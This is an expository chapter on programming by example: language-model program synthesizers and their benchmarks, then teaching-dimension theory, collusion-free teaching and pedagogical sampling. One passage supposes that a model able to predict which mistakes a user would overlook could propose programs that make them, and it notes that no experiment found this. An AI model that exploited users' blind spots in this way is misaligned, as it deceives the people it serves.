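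## Language models in place of hand-designed program languages

A language model trained on web text can already abbreviate names and read dates, so it doesn't need a new training set for each kind of task. It can also write Python, so engineers don't have to design a program language. Researchers developed this kind of synthesizer in stages, each relying more on data and less on an engineer's rules to decide which programs to prefer.

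### Learning to search, then learning the language

DeepCoder, which Matej Balog and colleagues presented in 2017, kept a hand-made language but used a neural network to guide the search for programs. The language works on lists of whole numbers, with operations such as Sort, Map and Filter. *Gradient-Based Program Synthesis with Neurally Interpreted Languages* (Macfarlane, Bonnet and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that sorts a list, adds one to each number, keeps the numbers above 3 and adds them up, which turns [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] into 15. DeepCoder's network estimates from the examples which operations the program contains, and the search tries those first.

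RobustFill, by Jacob Devlin and colleagues, came out the same year. Its network writes a text-editing program directly, in a language much like Flash Fill's, and can handle typing errors in the examples. Both networks learned from computer-generated programs in a hand-designed language, so they could learn which programs produce which outputs but not which programs people tend to want.

DreamCoder, which drew the red and white boards in Kumar and colleagues' experiment, also learns part of its language by turning code it often reuses into new commands. It then trains a neural network on the tasks it has solved and on programs it has made up with the new commands. The commands it learns depend on the tasks people give it.

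When a language model writes the programs, neither the programming language nor the preference among programs is designed for the tasks. Python can express the zebra program and DONTH as easily as any other program, so the language no longer rules out strange programs. The choice of program instead depends on which ones the model is likely to write, and that depends on the code and text people have published.

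### Sample and filter

The simplest method is to prompt a language model with the examples, have it write many programs, run each one on the example inputs and discard any that gives a wrong output. The synthesizer then returns one of the remaining programs at random.

Suppose a user has filled in two rows of names and the model writes 100 programs. Thirty are versions of A, which takes its initial from the first word, ten are versions of D, which takes it from the word before the last, and the other 60 contain mistakes. The filter removes those 60, so a program picked at random from the remaining 40 is a version of A three times out of four. How often the model writes a program therefore acts as a prior.

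The filter also makes an unreliable model useful. If only 2% of a model's programs are correct, 100 attempts will include at least one correct program 87% of the time.

Chan and Cotterell (2026), in *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors*, treat a language model explicitly as a prior over Python programs. The same program can be written in many ways, and the model may give one version more weight than another, so they add up the weights of all programs that give the same outputs on a sample of inputs. Their method collects examples until one such group has more than half of the remaining weight. They prove that, if each new example is informative enough, the method returns a wrong group only when that group began with more weight than the target's group and fits every example. Accuracy therefore depends on the prior, and they find that a language model's poorly calibrated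 weights limit accuracy in practice.

### Growing a training set from a few seeds

In 2024, language models were poor at programming by example without further training. Li and Ellis fine-tuned DeepSeekCoder, an open model already trained on source code. Fine-tuning required thousands of programs paired with examples, and no such collection existed, so they generated one from a small set of seed problems. They showed a language model a few seeds, asked it in English for more programs and inputs, and ran each program to get the outputs. For the list problems, they told the model that it was a computer science professor setting puzzles for a student.

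| Domain | Task | Seed problems | Synthetic problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists | Turn one list of whole numbers into another | 50 | 10,000 |
| Text | Make the kind of edits people make in spreadsheets | 40 | 10,000 |
| Graphics | Write a program that draws a given picture | 200 | 32,000 |

On list problems, the fine-tuned model beat GPT-4 and the best earlier search methods. On graphics problems, it received each picture as a 32-by-32 grid of digits, each giving the darkness of one part of the picture. It solved 90% of these problems, more than DreamCoder or either of two systems that also received a description of the picture in words.

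The synthesizer solved 82% of the text-editing test problems, compared with 33% for the version of Flash Fill in Excel for Mac. Li and Ellis used up to ten example pairs per problem, so this doesn't show how well the model would do with the one or two pairs that most users type. The model almost never succeeded at the first attempt and needed tens or hundreds of programs, which took a few minutes per problem on a graphics card. It wrote at least one correct program for 88% of the problems, but the synthesizer chose at random among the surviving programs and returned a wrong one for about 6% of the problems despite having a correct one.

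The choice of seeds made a large difference. A smaller version of the model solved 76% of the text problems when its seeds came from the same collection as the test, but 59% when they came from an easier collection. Li and Ellis recovered about ten percentage points of the loss by adding the problems the model had solved to the seeds and retraining it. The model's preference had to fit its users' tasks, much as Flash Fill's ranking had to fit the requests of Excel users.

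### Ambiguous tables

In *PBE Meets LLM*, Zhang and Park (2025) tested GPT-4o on rearranging whole tables. With one attempt per task and no fine-tuning, its programs filled in 79.7% of the data correctly on average. Two symbolic synthesizers, Foofah and Microsoft's PROSE, scored 57.1% and 47.3%. Each did well on the tasks its own developers had collected and badly on most others. The best result, 86.3%, came from running Foofah first and calling GPT-4o only when Foofah failed.

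GPT-4o did worst when an example was ambiguous. In one task, each row had an item code, a row number and an amount, and the output put all the amounts side by side in one row. The row numbers in the example ran 1, 2, 3, 4, so they could be read as positions in the output, and GPT-4o's program used them that way. The program crashed on the test table, where the row numbers ran 2, 4, 6, 8, 9. Zhang and Park report that 87% of the test cases with this kind of ambiguity failed.

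Another task was to extract the year each author died. The example turned "6-Nov-62" into 1962, but GPT-4o's program turned "2-Dec-65" into 2065. Zhang and Park attribute this error to a lack of common sense. Python's standard date functions probably don't explain it, even though they read two-digit years up to 68 as belonging to this century. A program that relied on them would also have turned the example's "62" into 2062, and a filter would have discarded it.

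### A rival that has read nothing

Hernandez, Saini and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4o with PushGP, a genetic programming system, in *GP and LLMs for Program Synthesis*. PushGP starts with random programs, favours those that do well on the examples and changes them at random, without any training on human text. Each system had 100 attempts at each of 25 tasks from programming courses and websites, with 200 examples per task. This table gives the number of successful attempts on four of the tasks.

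| Task | PushGP, examples only | GPT-4o, examples only | GPT-4o, description only | GPT-4o, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Join hyphenated words in camelCase | 1 | 95 | 100 | 100 |
| Reverse every word of five or more letters | 0 | 52 | 100 | 100 |
| Return the middle one or two characters | 75 | 9 | 100 | 99 |
| Divide each number by 3, round down, subtract 2 and add up the results | 56 | 2 | 100 | 100 |
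| Tasks solved at least once, out of 25 | 17 | 15 | 13 | 18 |

On the last of the four tasks, GPT-4o succeeded twice when given examples and every time when given a description. It could evidently write the program, so its difficulty was working out the rule from the examples. The rule is also arbitrary, which makes it a hard case for a preference learned from human text.

PushGP's results show that a synthesizer can work without human text if it has enough examples. PushGP had 200 examples, created 1,000 programs in each of up to 1,200 generations, and used a human-designed instruction set. With 50 examples, each system solved 14 tasks. A user who types two rows and wants the rest of the column filled can't supply nearly that many.

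### Harder tests in 2026

GPT-4o is now several generations old. In Zeng, Wang and colleagues' *Schema* (2026), GPT-6 Astra wrote and tested programs that described the rules of unfamiliar text games and won all 21 public games in one collection.

*PBEBench* (2025) is a harder test of search from fixed examples. A solution is a cascade, which is an ordered list of rules. Each rule replaces one short piece of text with another in the output of the rule before it. In an analysis of GPT-5 and a smaller model, cascade length was the strongest predictor of failure. Naik, Mathur and colleagues (2026) report in *REACOMP* that GPT-5 solved 72.4% of the easier tasks in one attempt. The open model gpt-oss-120b solved 62.5% in one attempt and 93.8% with up to 32. On the harder set, where cascades have up to 20 rules, it solved 68.4% with up to 32 attempts.

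Naik and colleagues count a task as solved when the program fits every pair the solver was given, even if a different program generated those pairs. *When Is Program Structure Required?* (Du, 2026) examines how far a program that fits the pairs can differ from the one that generated them. In one of Du's tasks, the original program replaces "ex" with "azw" and then "wa" with "y". For some strings, a single rule that replaces "exa" with "azy" produces the same output.

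| Input | The two original rules | The single rule |
|---|---|---|
| dzexa | dzazy | dzazy |
| iiiexa | iiiazy | iiiazy |
| wbawex | wbayzw | wbawex |

Both programs fit the first two rows, but the shorter one fails on the third. Du's method checks every possible single rule, so it can show that a set of examples needs at least two. In an archive of 1,008 tasks, 23 had been generated with two or three rules but could be solved with one.

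Du then compared 120 pairs of tasks that differed in one example, so that one version allowed a single rule and the other required two. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, solved 67 of the one-rule tasks and 12 of the two-rule tasks. A symbolic search with ten seconds per task solved all 120 one-rule tasks and 95 two-rule tasks. These results are weak evidence about the strongest models, which are far larger, but any model would face the same ambiguity because it is in the examples. For 60 of the 67 one-rule tasks that Qwen3-8B solved, its program failed on both of the inputs that Du had chosen to tell the short and long programs apart.

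Descriptions in words can remove this kind of ambiguity, and they remain the more common way to instruct a model. In *DatalogBench* (2026), models write programs in Datalog, a language for querying data, from requests in English. Claude Opus 5 did best, with 75.7% correct when it also had one example. Symbolic synthesizers that learned only from examples reached at most 36.0%. Both the system and the instructions differ in that comparison, so it doesn't show how much of the gap is due to the English requests.

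### "NY" and "New York"

Cascades take a lot of search but no knowledge of the world, whereas turning "NY" into "New York" and "CA" into "California" takes little search but requires knowing the state abbreviations. Li and Ellis's model solved this task by writing a Python dictionary with entries such as "AL": "Alabama" and looking up each code.

Those two examples supply only two entries in the table of state codes and names. The other 48 entries come to 500 characters, or 4,000 bits at eight bits a character. A prior that halves a program's weight for every extra bit would strongly prefer a short program that writes "New York" for "NY" and "California" for everything else. A language model is likely to write the full table instead, presumably because so many people have published one.

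Singh and Gulwani added a table of month names to their synthesizer, but they had to foresee that users would need it. Zhang and Park describe a task that few engineers would have foreseen, converting the names of languages into their standard two-letter codes. "Arabic" becomes "ar", but "Basque" becomes "eu", after Euskara, the Basque name for the language. GPT-4o solved this task and Foofah couldn't.

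World knowledge can also help choose among the programs that pass the filter. In *Program Synthesis via Test-Time Transduction*, the synthesizer runs these programs on the user's other rows, and where their results differ, a language model picks the most plausible output. One task turns "Conger, Minnesota(MN)" into "State: Minnesota". A program that copies the last word before the bracket would fit that example, but it would turn "Princeton, New Jersey(NJ)" into "State: Jersey". A model trained on text that includes the names of the states can reject that output without another example from the user.

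### Is this still programming without language?

In one sense, the user still specifies the task without language. The user types input-output pairs and never describes the task, and a Python interpreter, which processes no English, checks whether each program fits them. The model's training affects only which programs it proposes, which in Flash Fill were determined by an engineer's program language and ranking. Once the synthesizer returns the table of states, it works without the model, and anyone who knows a little Python can check it. Li and Ellis's graphics results also support this view, since their model did better from pictures alone than other systems did with pictures and words.

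The prompts do contain English. Li and Ellis ask for a function called "edit_text" that satisfies the examples, and the "examples only" prompt in Hernandez and colleagues' study asks GPT-4o to replicate the examples' "underlying mechanism". This wording matters little, because it reveals little about the particular task and a model could learn to work without it.

A more serious problem is that the model relies on what it learned from human text. Suppose someone replaced every letter in the examples with another according to a secret code. Searching for a cascade would be no harder, since the strings meant nothing to begin with. But "NY" and "New York" would become unrecognisable, and no synthesizer could work out what to write for the code that used to be "AK". The words in the cells were therefore part of the instructions, and the model could follow them only because it had learned what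 they refer to.

Kumar and Garrabrant worry about what a machine contains, however it receives its tasks. Flash Fill contains its designers' guesses about strings. A language model's training text contains enough material to build a model of humans, even if filling in a column of states never requires one.

The filter gives limited protection because it checks only the rows that the user has filled in. On every other row, the output depends on which programs the model proposed. A model that could predict which mistakes a user would overlook could propose programs that make them. None of these experiments found a model doing so, and turning 1965 into 2065 looks like an ordinary bug. But the second premise of the argument for examples requires a preference among programs that is independent of people, and the model's preference comes almost entirely from what people have written.

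### Leaving the language model out

One alternative is to train a network only on synthetic tasks. Macfarlane and colleagues built a synthesizer that learns its own program language from input-output pairs, without text or example programs. One network turns the pairs into a sequence of symbols, and another executes them one at a time. During training, the first network receives all but one of the pairs for a task, and the second has to produce the output for the remaining pair. To solve a new task, the system adjusts its first guess at the program in small steps to fit the examples better.

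In one test, the system had to shift a sequence to the left, after training on shifts of one to five places. It learned to use symbol 231 for a shift of one place and symbol 476 for a shift of two. For a shift of eight places, it found a program with four 231s and two 476s. It got 99% of the shifts longer than five places right, while the other neural methods in the comparison got at most 3%.

This system contains no human text, but people still chose its tasks. For a larger test, Macfarlane and colleagues generated 11.6 million tasks with DeepCoder's hand-made language. If that language had included DONTH, the system would presumably have invented a symbol for it. The system's programs also have no conditional branches, which Gulwani's language needed for the phone numbers.

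The other alternative is to have a language model build a symbolic synthesizer and then run the synthesizer alone. Naik and colleagues gave coding agents about 100 PBEBench tasks, along with gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning about them, and had the agents write a solver in ordinary Python. They made seven solvers for about $7. Together, the solvers solved 84.7% of the harder tasks, counting a task as solved if at least one of them solved it. gpt-oss-120b solved 68.4% directly, at a cost of about $58.

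The solvers seem to have gained mostly ways of searching from the model. When Naik and colleagues left out the written reasoning, one agent's solver fell from 74.7% to 24.8% on the harder tasks, a much bigger difference than between solvers built from the same material. Reasoning about how to replace letters in strings like "dzexa" contains very little about people. The solver is also a readable file of code, and it's hard to see where it would keep a representation of its user.

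The solvers are narrow, however. Naik and colleagues also tested them on real data about how sounds change between related languages. Together they reached 80.1%, but only about 30% when the rules had to be compact, which suggests that they often wrote rules for individual words instead of finding general sound changes. They also couldn't complete the column of states, because nothing in their replacement language links "AK" to "Alaska". Somebody would have to add the names, as Singh and Gulwani did for the months.

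## Helpful examples, secret codes and the theory of teaching

Some examples are far more useful than others. The row for John Maynard Keynes, for instance, separates program A (initial from the first word) from program D (initial from the word before the last), which no two-word name can do. Learning theorists have worked out how few examples a helpful teacher needs, and the number falls as the learner relies more on how the teacher chooses them. The third premise of the argument for examples excludes information about how the teacher chooses, since it holds that the machine learns nothing from the pairs about the person who chose them beyond the mapping from inputs to outputs.

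### Taking examples literally

The theory mostly deals with rules that label each item on a list as in or out. An example is an item with its correct label. Learning theorists call the set of candidate rules the concept class, and they assume that teacher and learner both know it. Suppose a disk holds m files and at most one is infected. The class then has m + 1 rules, one for each file that might be infected and one for a clean disk.

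A teaching set for a rule is a set of examples that fits that rule and no other rule in the class. The teaching dimension of a class H is the number of examples needed for the rule that is hardest to teach:

TD(H) = the maximum, over all rules C in H, of the size of C's smallest teaching set.

Shinohara and Miyano (1991) and Goldman and Kearns (1995) proposed this measure, the teaching dimension, and *Optimal Collusion-Free Teaching* (Kirkpatrick, Simon and Zilles, 2019) compares it with several later ones. In the disk example, "file 7 is infected" is a complete teaching set. A clean disk takes all m examples, because after m − 1 clean files the last one could still be infected. With a thousand files, the teaching dimension is therefore 1,000, although a single example is enough for every rule except "no file is infected".

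The definition assumes a literal learner, which uses only whether a rule is consistent with the examples. Such a learner fully satisfies the third premise, since it would give the same answer if the same examples had turned up by chance. However, it can need a very large number of examples. The definition also covers programs, with inputs as the items and outputs as the labels, and in a language that can express the zebra programs, no program has a finite teaching set. Anyone using such a language has to narrow the class of programs or let the learner assume something more.

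### Messages hidden in correct examples

The teacher and learner could agree on a code. They could number the items and the rules in advance and use item i to mean rule i, whatever the rule says about that item. Learning theorists call this collusion. *Tournaments, Johnson Graphs, and NC-Teaching* (Simon, 2022) describes the worry as a teacher encoding the rule itself, perhaps as a formula or a neural network, in the choice of examples.

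It could happen in a spreadsheet. Suppose a user types these five rows:

| Name | Output |
|---|---|
| Fay Adams | Adams, F |
| Ian Brown | Brown, I |
| Rosa Cole | Cole, R |
| Sam Dunn | Dunn, S |
| Tom Ellis | Ellis, T |

A and D both fit every row. But the last letters spell FIRST, so a learner that looked for messages would take the initial from the first word. Although each pair is a correct example, together they contain an English instruction. Even the first premise, that the pairs contain no natural language, depends on how the user picks the rows.

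Goldman and Mathias proposed a test for collusion in 1996. The teacher's examples must be true of the rule the teacher has in mind. If the learner identifies the rule from those examples, it must still give the same answer after seeing any additional examples that are true of the rule.

Suppose the agreed rows for D spell PREV in the same way, also using two-word names. If the learner receives both groups of rows at once, it has A's teaching set plus more rows that are true of A, so it must answer A. By the same reasoning, it must answer D. It can't do both, so this code fails the test. Numbering the rules fails whenever two rules agree on both of the items that stand for them.

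*The Computational Complexity of Positive Non-Clashing Teaching in Graphs* (Ganian, Khazaliya and colleagues, 2025) calls the test the "gold standard" for preventing a hidden channel between teacher and learner. Kirkpatrick and colleagues are more cautious and note that nobody has a general definition of collusion.

### Learning from what the teacher leaves out

Some ways of teaching pass the test and still need fewer examples than literal teaching. In recursive teaching, the teacher starts with the rules that are easiest to teach, sets them aside, and repeats the process with the rest until none are left. The examples for a rule only have to exclude the other rules that remain at that stage. In the disk example, the rules with an infected file come first and need one example each. That leaves only the clean disk, which needs no examples. A learner that receives none concludes that the disk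 is clean, because the teacher would have pointed out an infected file.

That conclusion depends on knowing how the teacher behaves, since an empty set of examples fits every rule. However, the convention requires little prior agreement. As Doliwa, Fan and colleagues (2014) explain in *Recursive Teaching Dimension, VC-Dimension and Sample Compression*, recursive teaching follows a fixed procedure that doesn't depend on any ordering of the items or the rules, so teacher and learner can each work through it alone, as long as both know they are using it.

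Preference-based teaching uses a ranking of the possible rules, and the teacher gives just enough examples to make the target the highest-ranked rule that fits them. For a finite class of rules, the best ranking needs exactly as many examples as recursive teaching does. Rankings also work for many infinite classes where recursive teaching doesn't.

Flash Fill works this way if the user knows its ranking. If A ranks above B, C and D, the row for Rick Rashid is enough to teach A, but a user who doesn't know the ranking would be safer starting with Keynes. *Finite Biased Teaching with Infinite Concept Classes* (Hernández-Orallo and Telle, 2018) makes explicit that the learner uses a ranking to choose among rules and the teacher uses it to design the examples.

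### No-clash teaching

Kirkpatrick and colleagues asked how few examples any method could need and still pass Goldman and Mathias's test. They say that two rules clash if each fits the other's teaching set. In no-clash teaching, the teacher may assign any correct examples to the rules as long as no two rules clash. A literal learner needs each rule's teaching set to exclude every other rule, whereas no-clash teaching requires only that, for any two rules, one rule's teaching set excludes the other rule.

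The proof that this is optimal has two parts. The first shows that if a teacher and learner pass the test, no two of their rules can clash. If two rules did clash, combining their teaching sets would produce examples that are true of both rules, and the learner would have to give both answers, as with FIRST and PREV.

Second, given any no-clash teacher, we can build a learner that passes the test. The learner looks for a rule that fits all the examples and whose teaching set is among them. There can't be two such rules, because each would fit the other's teaching set. The learner therefore finds the right rule, and further correct examples don't change its answer. So no method that passes the test can need fewer examples than the best no-clash teacher. The proof doesn't require yes-or-no labels, so it holds for programs too.

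Kirkpatrick and colleagues illustrate the gain with four items in a ring. We can think of the items as the quarters of a year, and each rule as a pair of consecutive quarters when a shop might be open.

| Shop is open in | The one example | Other season that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Q1 and Q2 | Open in Q1 | Q4 and Q1 |
| Q2 and Q3 | Open in Q2 | Q1 and Q2 |
| Q3 and Q4 | Open in Q3 | Q2 and Q3 |
| Q4 and Q1 | Open in Q4 | Q3 and Q4 |

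Any single example fits two seasons, so literal teaching takes two examples. One is enough if the teacher always names the quarter in which the shop opens. No ranking of the seasons could achieve this, because the learner would have to rank "Q1 and Q2" above "Q4 and Q1", "Q2 and Q3" above "Q1 and Q2", and so on around the ring until "Q4 and Q1" ranked above itself.

Naming the quarter when the shop closes would work equally well, but "open in Q1" would then mean "Q4 and Q1". The shop's hours don't determine which convention is being used.

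### Codes that pass the test

The arbitrariness is easier to see in a class that contains every subset of two items, such as milk and sugar in a cup of tea. The tea can be ordered four ways, with milk, sugar, both or neither. A literal learner needs two examples to identify the order, but Kirkpatrick and colleagues give a code that needs only one. The second code below comes from swapping milk and sugar in the first.

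| Statement | Meaning in the first code | Meaning in the second code |
|---|---|---|
| Milk | milk and sugar | milk only |
| No milk | neither | sugar only |
| Sugar | sugar only | milk and sugar |
| No sugar | milk only | neither |

Every statement is true of the order it stands for, and these two codes are the only one-example codes that pass the test. Yet in the first code, a learner told only "milk" also adds sugar, only because the two parties agreed on this.

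To cover more items, the teacher can split them into pairs and send one statement about each pair, so ten items take five examples instead of ten. But the test prevents some savings, as shown in the last column of this table, which gives the number of examples needed for the hardest rule in each class.

| Method | Disk with m files | Seasonal shop | All subsets of five items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal teaching | m | 2 | 5 |
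| Recursive or preference-based teaching | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| No-clash teaching | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Any code that uses only true examples | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Five items have 32 subsets, and there are 40 ways to pick two items and label them, so two examples could be enough for a code that identifies each subset. Kirkpatrick and colleagues point out that such a code exists but fails Goldman and Mathias's test.

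Simon found a more extreme case by turning sports tournaments into concept classes. Suppose n players have all played one another, with no draws. Each player has a rule that contains that player and everyone they beat. To teach player j's rule, the teacher gives the single example "player j is in". For any two players, the loser's rule doesn't contain the winner, so the winner's example excludes the loser's rule and the two rules don't clash.

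Simon proved that when n is large, some tournaments produce classes whose recursive dimension grows with the logarithm of n, though the no-clash dimension is always 1. In these classes, item j stands for rule j, as in the numbering scheme, and this code passes Goldman and Mathias's test. The test therefore allows a rule to be named by an agreed sign, as long as, for any two rules, at least one rule's sign is false of the other.

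### Measuring examples in bits

Counting examples is misleading when a single example can be very long. A user who can type any text as an input could put the source code of the program they want into one example. Telle, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2019), in *The Teaching Size*, therefore measure the total length of the examples. They study learners that prefer simple programs in universal languages, which can express any computable function. They find that the examples are usually shorter than the programs they identify. A few odd numbers, for instance, can take up less space than a program that tests whether a number is odd.

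The rest of the information has to come from the learner. Garcia-Piqueras and Hernández-Orallo (2021), in *Conditional Teaching Size*, discuss a limit on this effect that depends on the complexity of the target. There is a limit because the learner can be treated as a program too. Running it on the examples produces the target program, so the learner and the examples together describe the target. The examples can therefore be shorter than the target's shortest description by at most about the length of the learner, which may be far longer than anything a user would type into a spreadsheet.

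The teacher also has to know the learner's programming language, or a lesson meant to convey DAY could end up teaching DONTH.

### Do chosen examples ever need to outnumber the VC dimension?

The earlier formula for the number of random examples depends on the size of the class, so it doesn't work for infinite classes. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension can be used instead of size. A class shatters a set of items if its rules produce every possible combination of labels on them, and the VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. For example, rules of the form "every date from this day to that day" shatter any two dates, but they can't shatter three because no such rule includes the first and third dates without the second. Their VC dimension is therefore 2.

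The VC dimension largely determines how many random examples a learner needs, and theorists have long wondered whether it also limits the number a teacher needs. For literal teaching it doesn't, because the disk class has VC dimension 1, since two files can't both be infected, but teaching dimension m. The teaching dimension can also be smaller than the VC dimension. If every rule in a class contained one extra item that no other rule had, a single example could teach any rule, however large the VC dimension.

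Recursive teaching is more closely related to the VC dimension. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Recursive Teaching Dimension of Finite VC Classes* (2017) proves that a class of VC dimension d has a recursive teaching dimension of at most 39.3752d² − 3.6330d. The same bound holds for no-clash teaching, which never needs more examples than recursive teaching. The bound is loose, allowing about 150 examples when d is 2. Kirkpatrick and colleagues knew of no class whose no-clash dimension exceeds its VC dimension and asked whether one exists.

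In April 2026, Liu and Li announced a proof that no finite class of this kind exists, in *The No-Clash Teaching Dimension is Bounded by VC Dimension*. For a class of VC dimension d, they consider every set of d labelled examples and pick out the sets that fit exactly one rule. They assign each of these sets to the rule it fits, remove those rules and repeat with the remaining rules. The proof needs at least one set to fit exactly one rule in every round.

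If that were always so, the order of removal would be a plan for recursive teaching with at most d examples per rule, so the recursive dimension could never exceed the VC dimension. But Doliwa and colleagues present a class, found by Manfred Warmuth, with VC dimension 2 and recursive dimension 3.

Warmuth's class is small enough to check by hand. It has ten rules over five items, which are numbered 1 to 5 and arranged in a circle. Five of the rules are the pairs of neighbours, such as {1,2}. The other five each add the opposite item to one of these pairs, as in {1,2,4}. The class doesn't shatter any three items, because no rule contains three consecutive items, and for any other three, such as 1, 2 and 4, no rule leaves out all of them. The next table lists the rules that fit each possible pair of labels, first for two neighbouring items and then for two that aren't neighbours.

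| Items | Both in | Only the first in | Only the second in | Neither in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | {1,2}, {1,2,4} | {1,5}, {1,3,4}, {1,3,5} | {2,3}, {2,3,5}, {2,4,5} | {3,4}, {4,5} |
| 1 and 3 | {1,3,4}, {1,3,5} | {1,2}, {1,5}, {1,2,4} | {2,3}, {3,4}, {2,3,5} | {4,5}, {2,4,5} |

Every other pair of items is a rotation of one of these two. Two examples therefore always fit two or three rules, never exactly one. Liu and Li's procedure then can't remove anything in its first round, so their proof fails for this class.

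The theorem could still be true. Kirkpatrick and colleagues had already shown that Warmuth's class has a no-clash dimension of 2, the same as its VC dimension, so it isn't a counterexample to the bound. Khazaliya and Kuske (2026), in *On Collusion-Free Teaching in Planar Graphs*, still described the general question as open in October. They proved the bound for one family of classes, built from networks that can be drawn without crossing lines. Each rule in these classes consists of a point and its direct neighbours, and two examples are always enough to teach it.

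Researchers have made more progress on the related question of how few examples from a labelled sample are enough to reconstruct all of its labels. Cai, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Quadratic Sample Compression for All VC Classes*, proved in November that the number needed grows no faster than d² log² d. Floyd and Warmuth's 1995 conjecture that it grows only in proportion to d is still open, according to *Proper sample compression schemes for VC classes* (2026).

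### How much the two sides have to share

A bound by the VC dimension would mean that teachers never need many examples for a simple class, but it wouldn't change what the learner has to know about the teacher. A literal learner needs only the list of candidate rules. Recursive teaching adds a recipe, preference-based teaching adds a ranking, and no-clash teaching can require a code that neither side could have worked out from the rules alone. Such codes can also be hard to find. Kirkpatrick and colleagues proved that it is NP-hard to decide whether a class has a no-clash code with one example per rule, so there is probably no efficient general method for deciding this. A person and a machine are therefore unlikely to arrive at the same code separately.

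The teacher can adapt instead of the machine. In preference-based teaching, the learner applies its own ranking and needs no information about the teacher, but the teacher has to know the ranking. Flash Fill users adapt to the tool this way when they start with an example of each format in the column. This is consistent with the third premise, because the machine treats the rows the same way no matter who provides them. The ranking may still contain human information, but that is a problem for the second premise, not the third.

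An agreed code is harder to reconcile with the third premise. The learner that takes "milk" to mean milk and sugar gets this meaning from a table of what the teacher says for each order. If the teacher is a person, the table describes a person's behavior, so on a literal reading it is a human model. It is even smaller than Flash Fill's learned ranking and contains nothing about what the teacher would approve of or fail to notice.

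The code also has some features of a language. The two sides agreed on what its signs mean and could have chosen other meanings, and signs for separate pairs of items combine into a message about all of them. But unlike a word, each sign has to be true of the rule it stands for, and the code can't express any rule outside the class. This makes it more like a book of flag signals than like English, so the first premise still holds as long as nobody uses the rows to spell out words.

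Spreadsheet users haven't agreed on a code with the software, but someone who sees "Q1" given as the only example of a shop's season might well guess that the season starts then. Experiments can test whether people choose and read examples this predictably.

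## How people choose examples and what learners read into them

What a learner can conclude from an example depends on where the example came from. Suppose a computer accepts or rejects numbers according to a hidden rule, and a learner finds out that it accepts 16. *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning* (Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths, 2014) describes three assumptions the learner could make about where the 16 came from. In weak sampling, somebody picked 16 without regard to the rule, and the computer accepted it. In strong sampling, somebody drew 16 at random from the numbers the computer accepts. In pedagogical sampling, a teacher who knows the rule chose 16 to help the learner find it.

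A learner that assumes weak sampling is a literal learner. Every rule that accepts 16 explains the computer's answer equally well, so the example only eliminates rules that reject 16. Under the other two assumptions, the learner can also use the fact that it saw 16 rather than another number.

### The size principle

Suppose the learner sees that 8, 2 and 64 are also accepted. "Even numbers" and "powers of two" both fit. From 2 to 100, there are 50 even numbers but only six powers of two. Suppose also that the learner initially thought "even numbers" was ten times as likely because it is a more common rule.

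Under strong sampling, the chance of drawing 16 is 1 in 6 if the rule is "powers of two" and 1 in 50 if it is "even numbers". Each example therefore multiplies the odds in favour of "powers of two" by 50/6, or about 8.3.

| Examples so far | Odds under weak sampling | Odds under strong sampling |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 to 1 for even numbers | 10 to 1 for even numbers |
| 16 | 10 to 1 for even numbers | 1.2 to 1 for even numbers |
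| 16, 8 | 10 to 1 for even numbers | 6.9 to 1 for powers of two |
| 16, 8, 2 | 10 to 1 for even numbers | 58 to 1 for powers of two |
| 16, 8, 2, 64 | 10 to 1 for even numbers | 482 to 1 for powers of two |

The same four numbers support different rules under the two assumptions. If the rule were "even numbers", four random draws would all be powers of two only about once in 4,800 tries. Psychologists call the preference for smaller sets the size principle. If a rule h accepts |h| numbers, the probability of drawing n particular examples is 1/|h|ⁿ, so the advantage of a smaller set grows exponentially with the number of examples.

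In *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning*, Tenenbaum tested whether people reason this way. Eight people saw examples of numbers that fit hidden rules and rated how likely other numbers were to fit. When the only example was 16, they gave most numbers similar ratings. When the examples were 16, 8, 2 and 64, they rated the other powers of two close to 1 and everything else close to 0. A model that used the size principle explained 91% of the variation in the ratings, compared with 74% for a model that only checked whether each rule fit the examples.

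Eight people is a small sample, and later results are less clear-cut. Fernbach (2006), in *Sampling Assumptions and the Size Principle in Property Induction*, found that people followed the size principle more often, but not consistently, when they knew that the examples were drawn at random from the rule's cases. Hendrickson, Perfors and colleagues (2019), in *Sample size, number of categories and sampling assumptions*, reported that more examples don't always make people generalise more narrowly.

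The size principle helps with some kinds of programming by example. Suppose a text file has 1,000 words, 20 of them phone numbers, and a user highlights three of the phone numbers. "Select everything" and "select the phone numbers" both fit, but strong sampling favours the second by 50³, or 125,000 to 1. The principle doesn't help with a column of names, because programs A and D each give exactly one output for every name, so they have the same number of correct pairs and neither is the smaller set. For input-output pairs like these, the learner can infer something from the choice of rows only by assuming that the user chose them for a reason.

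### Teachers and learners who reason about each other

Shafto and colleagues model pedagogical sampling with two equations. T(d | h) is the probability that a teacher gives examples d when the rule is h, and L(h | d) is the probability that the learner assigns to h after seeing d. P(h) is the learner's prior, and ∝ means "is proportional to".

T(d | h) ∝ L(h | d)^α

L(h | d) ∝ T(d | h) × P(h)

In the first equation, the teacher favours examples that would lead the learner to the right rule, and α sets how strongly. At α = 0, the teacher picks at random from the true examples, and as α grows, the teacher settles on the best ones. Shafto and colleagues use α = 1 throughout. The second equation is Bayes' rule for a learner who knows that the teacher chooses this way.

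Each equation depends on the other, so the calculation alternates between them. It starts with what a learner would conclude from randomly chosen examples, then finds which examples a teacher would choose for that learner, then what a learner who expected those choices would conclude. This repeats until the numbers stop changing.

A small game shows the effect. A line covers one or more neighbouring squares in a row of three, and the teacher labels two of the squares as covered or not covered. Suppose the teacher labels the left square as covered and the right one as not covered. The line could cover the left square alone or the left and middle squares, and a literal learner gives each a probability of 50%.

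But a teacher with the shorter line could have said "left yes, middle no", which fits no other line. A teacher with the longer line had no such option, because every pair of labels that fits it also fits another line. After one round of reasoning, the teacher says "left yes, right no" 20% of the time for the shorter line and 33% of the time for the longer one. The learner therefore takes the absence of "left yes, middle no" as evidence for the longer line and gives it a probability of 62.5%. The next round raises this to 69%, and it approaches 100% with further rounds.

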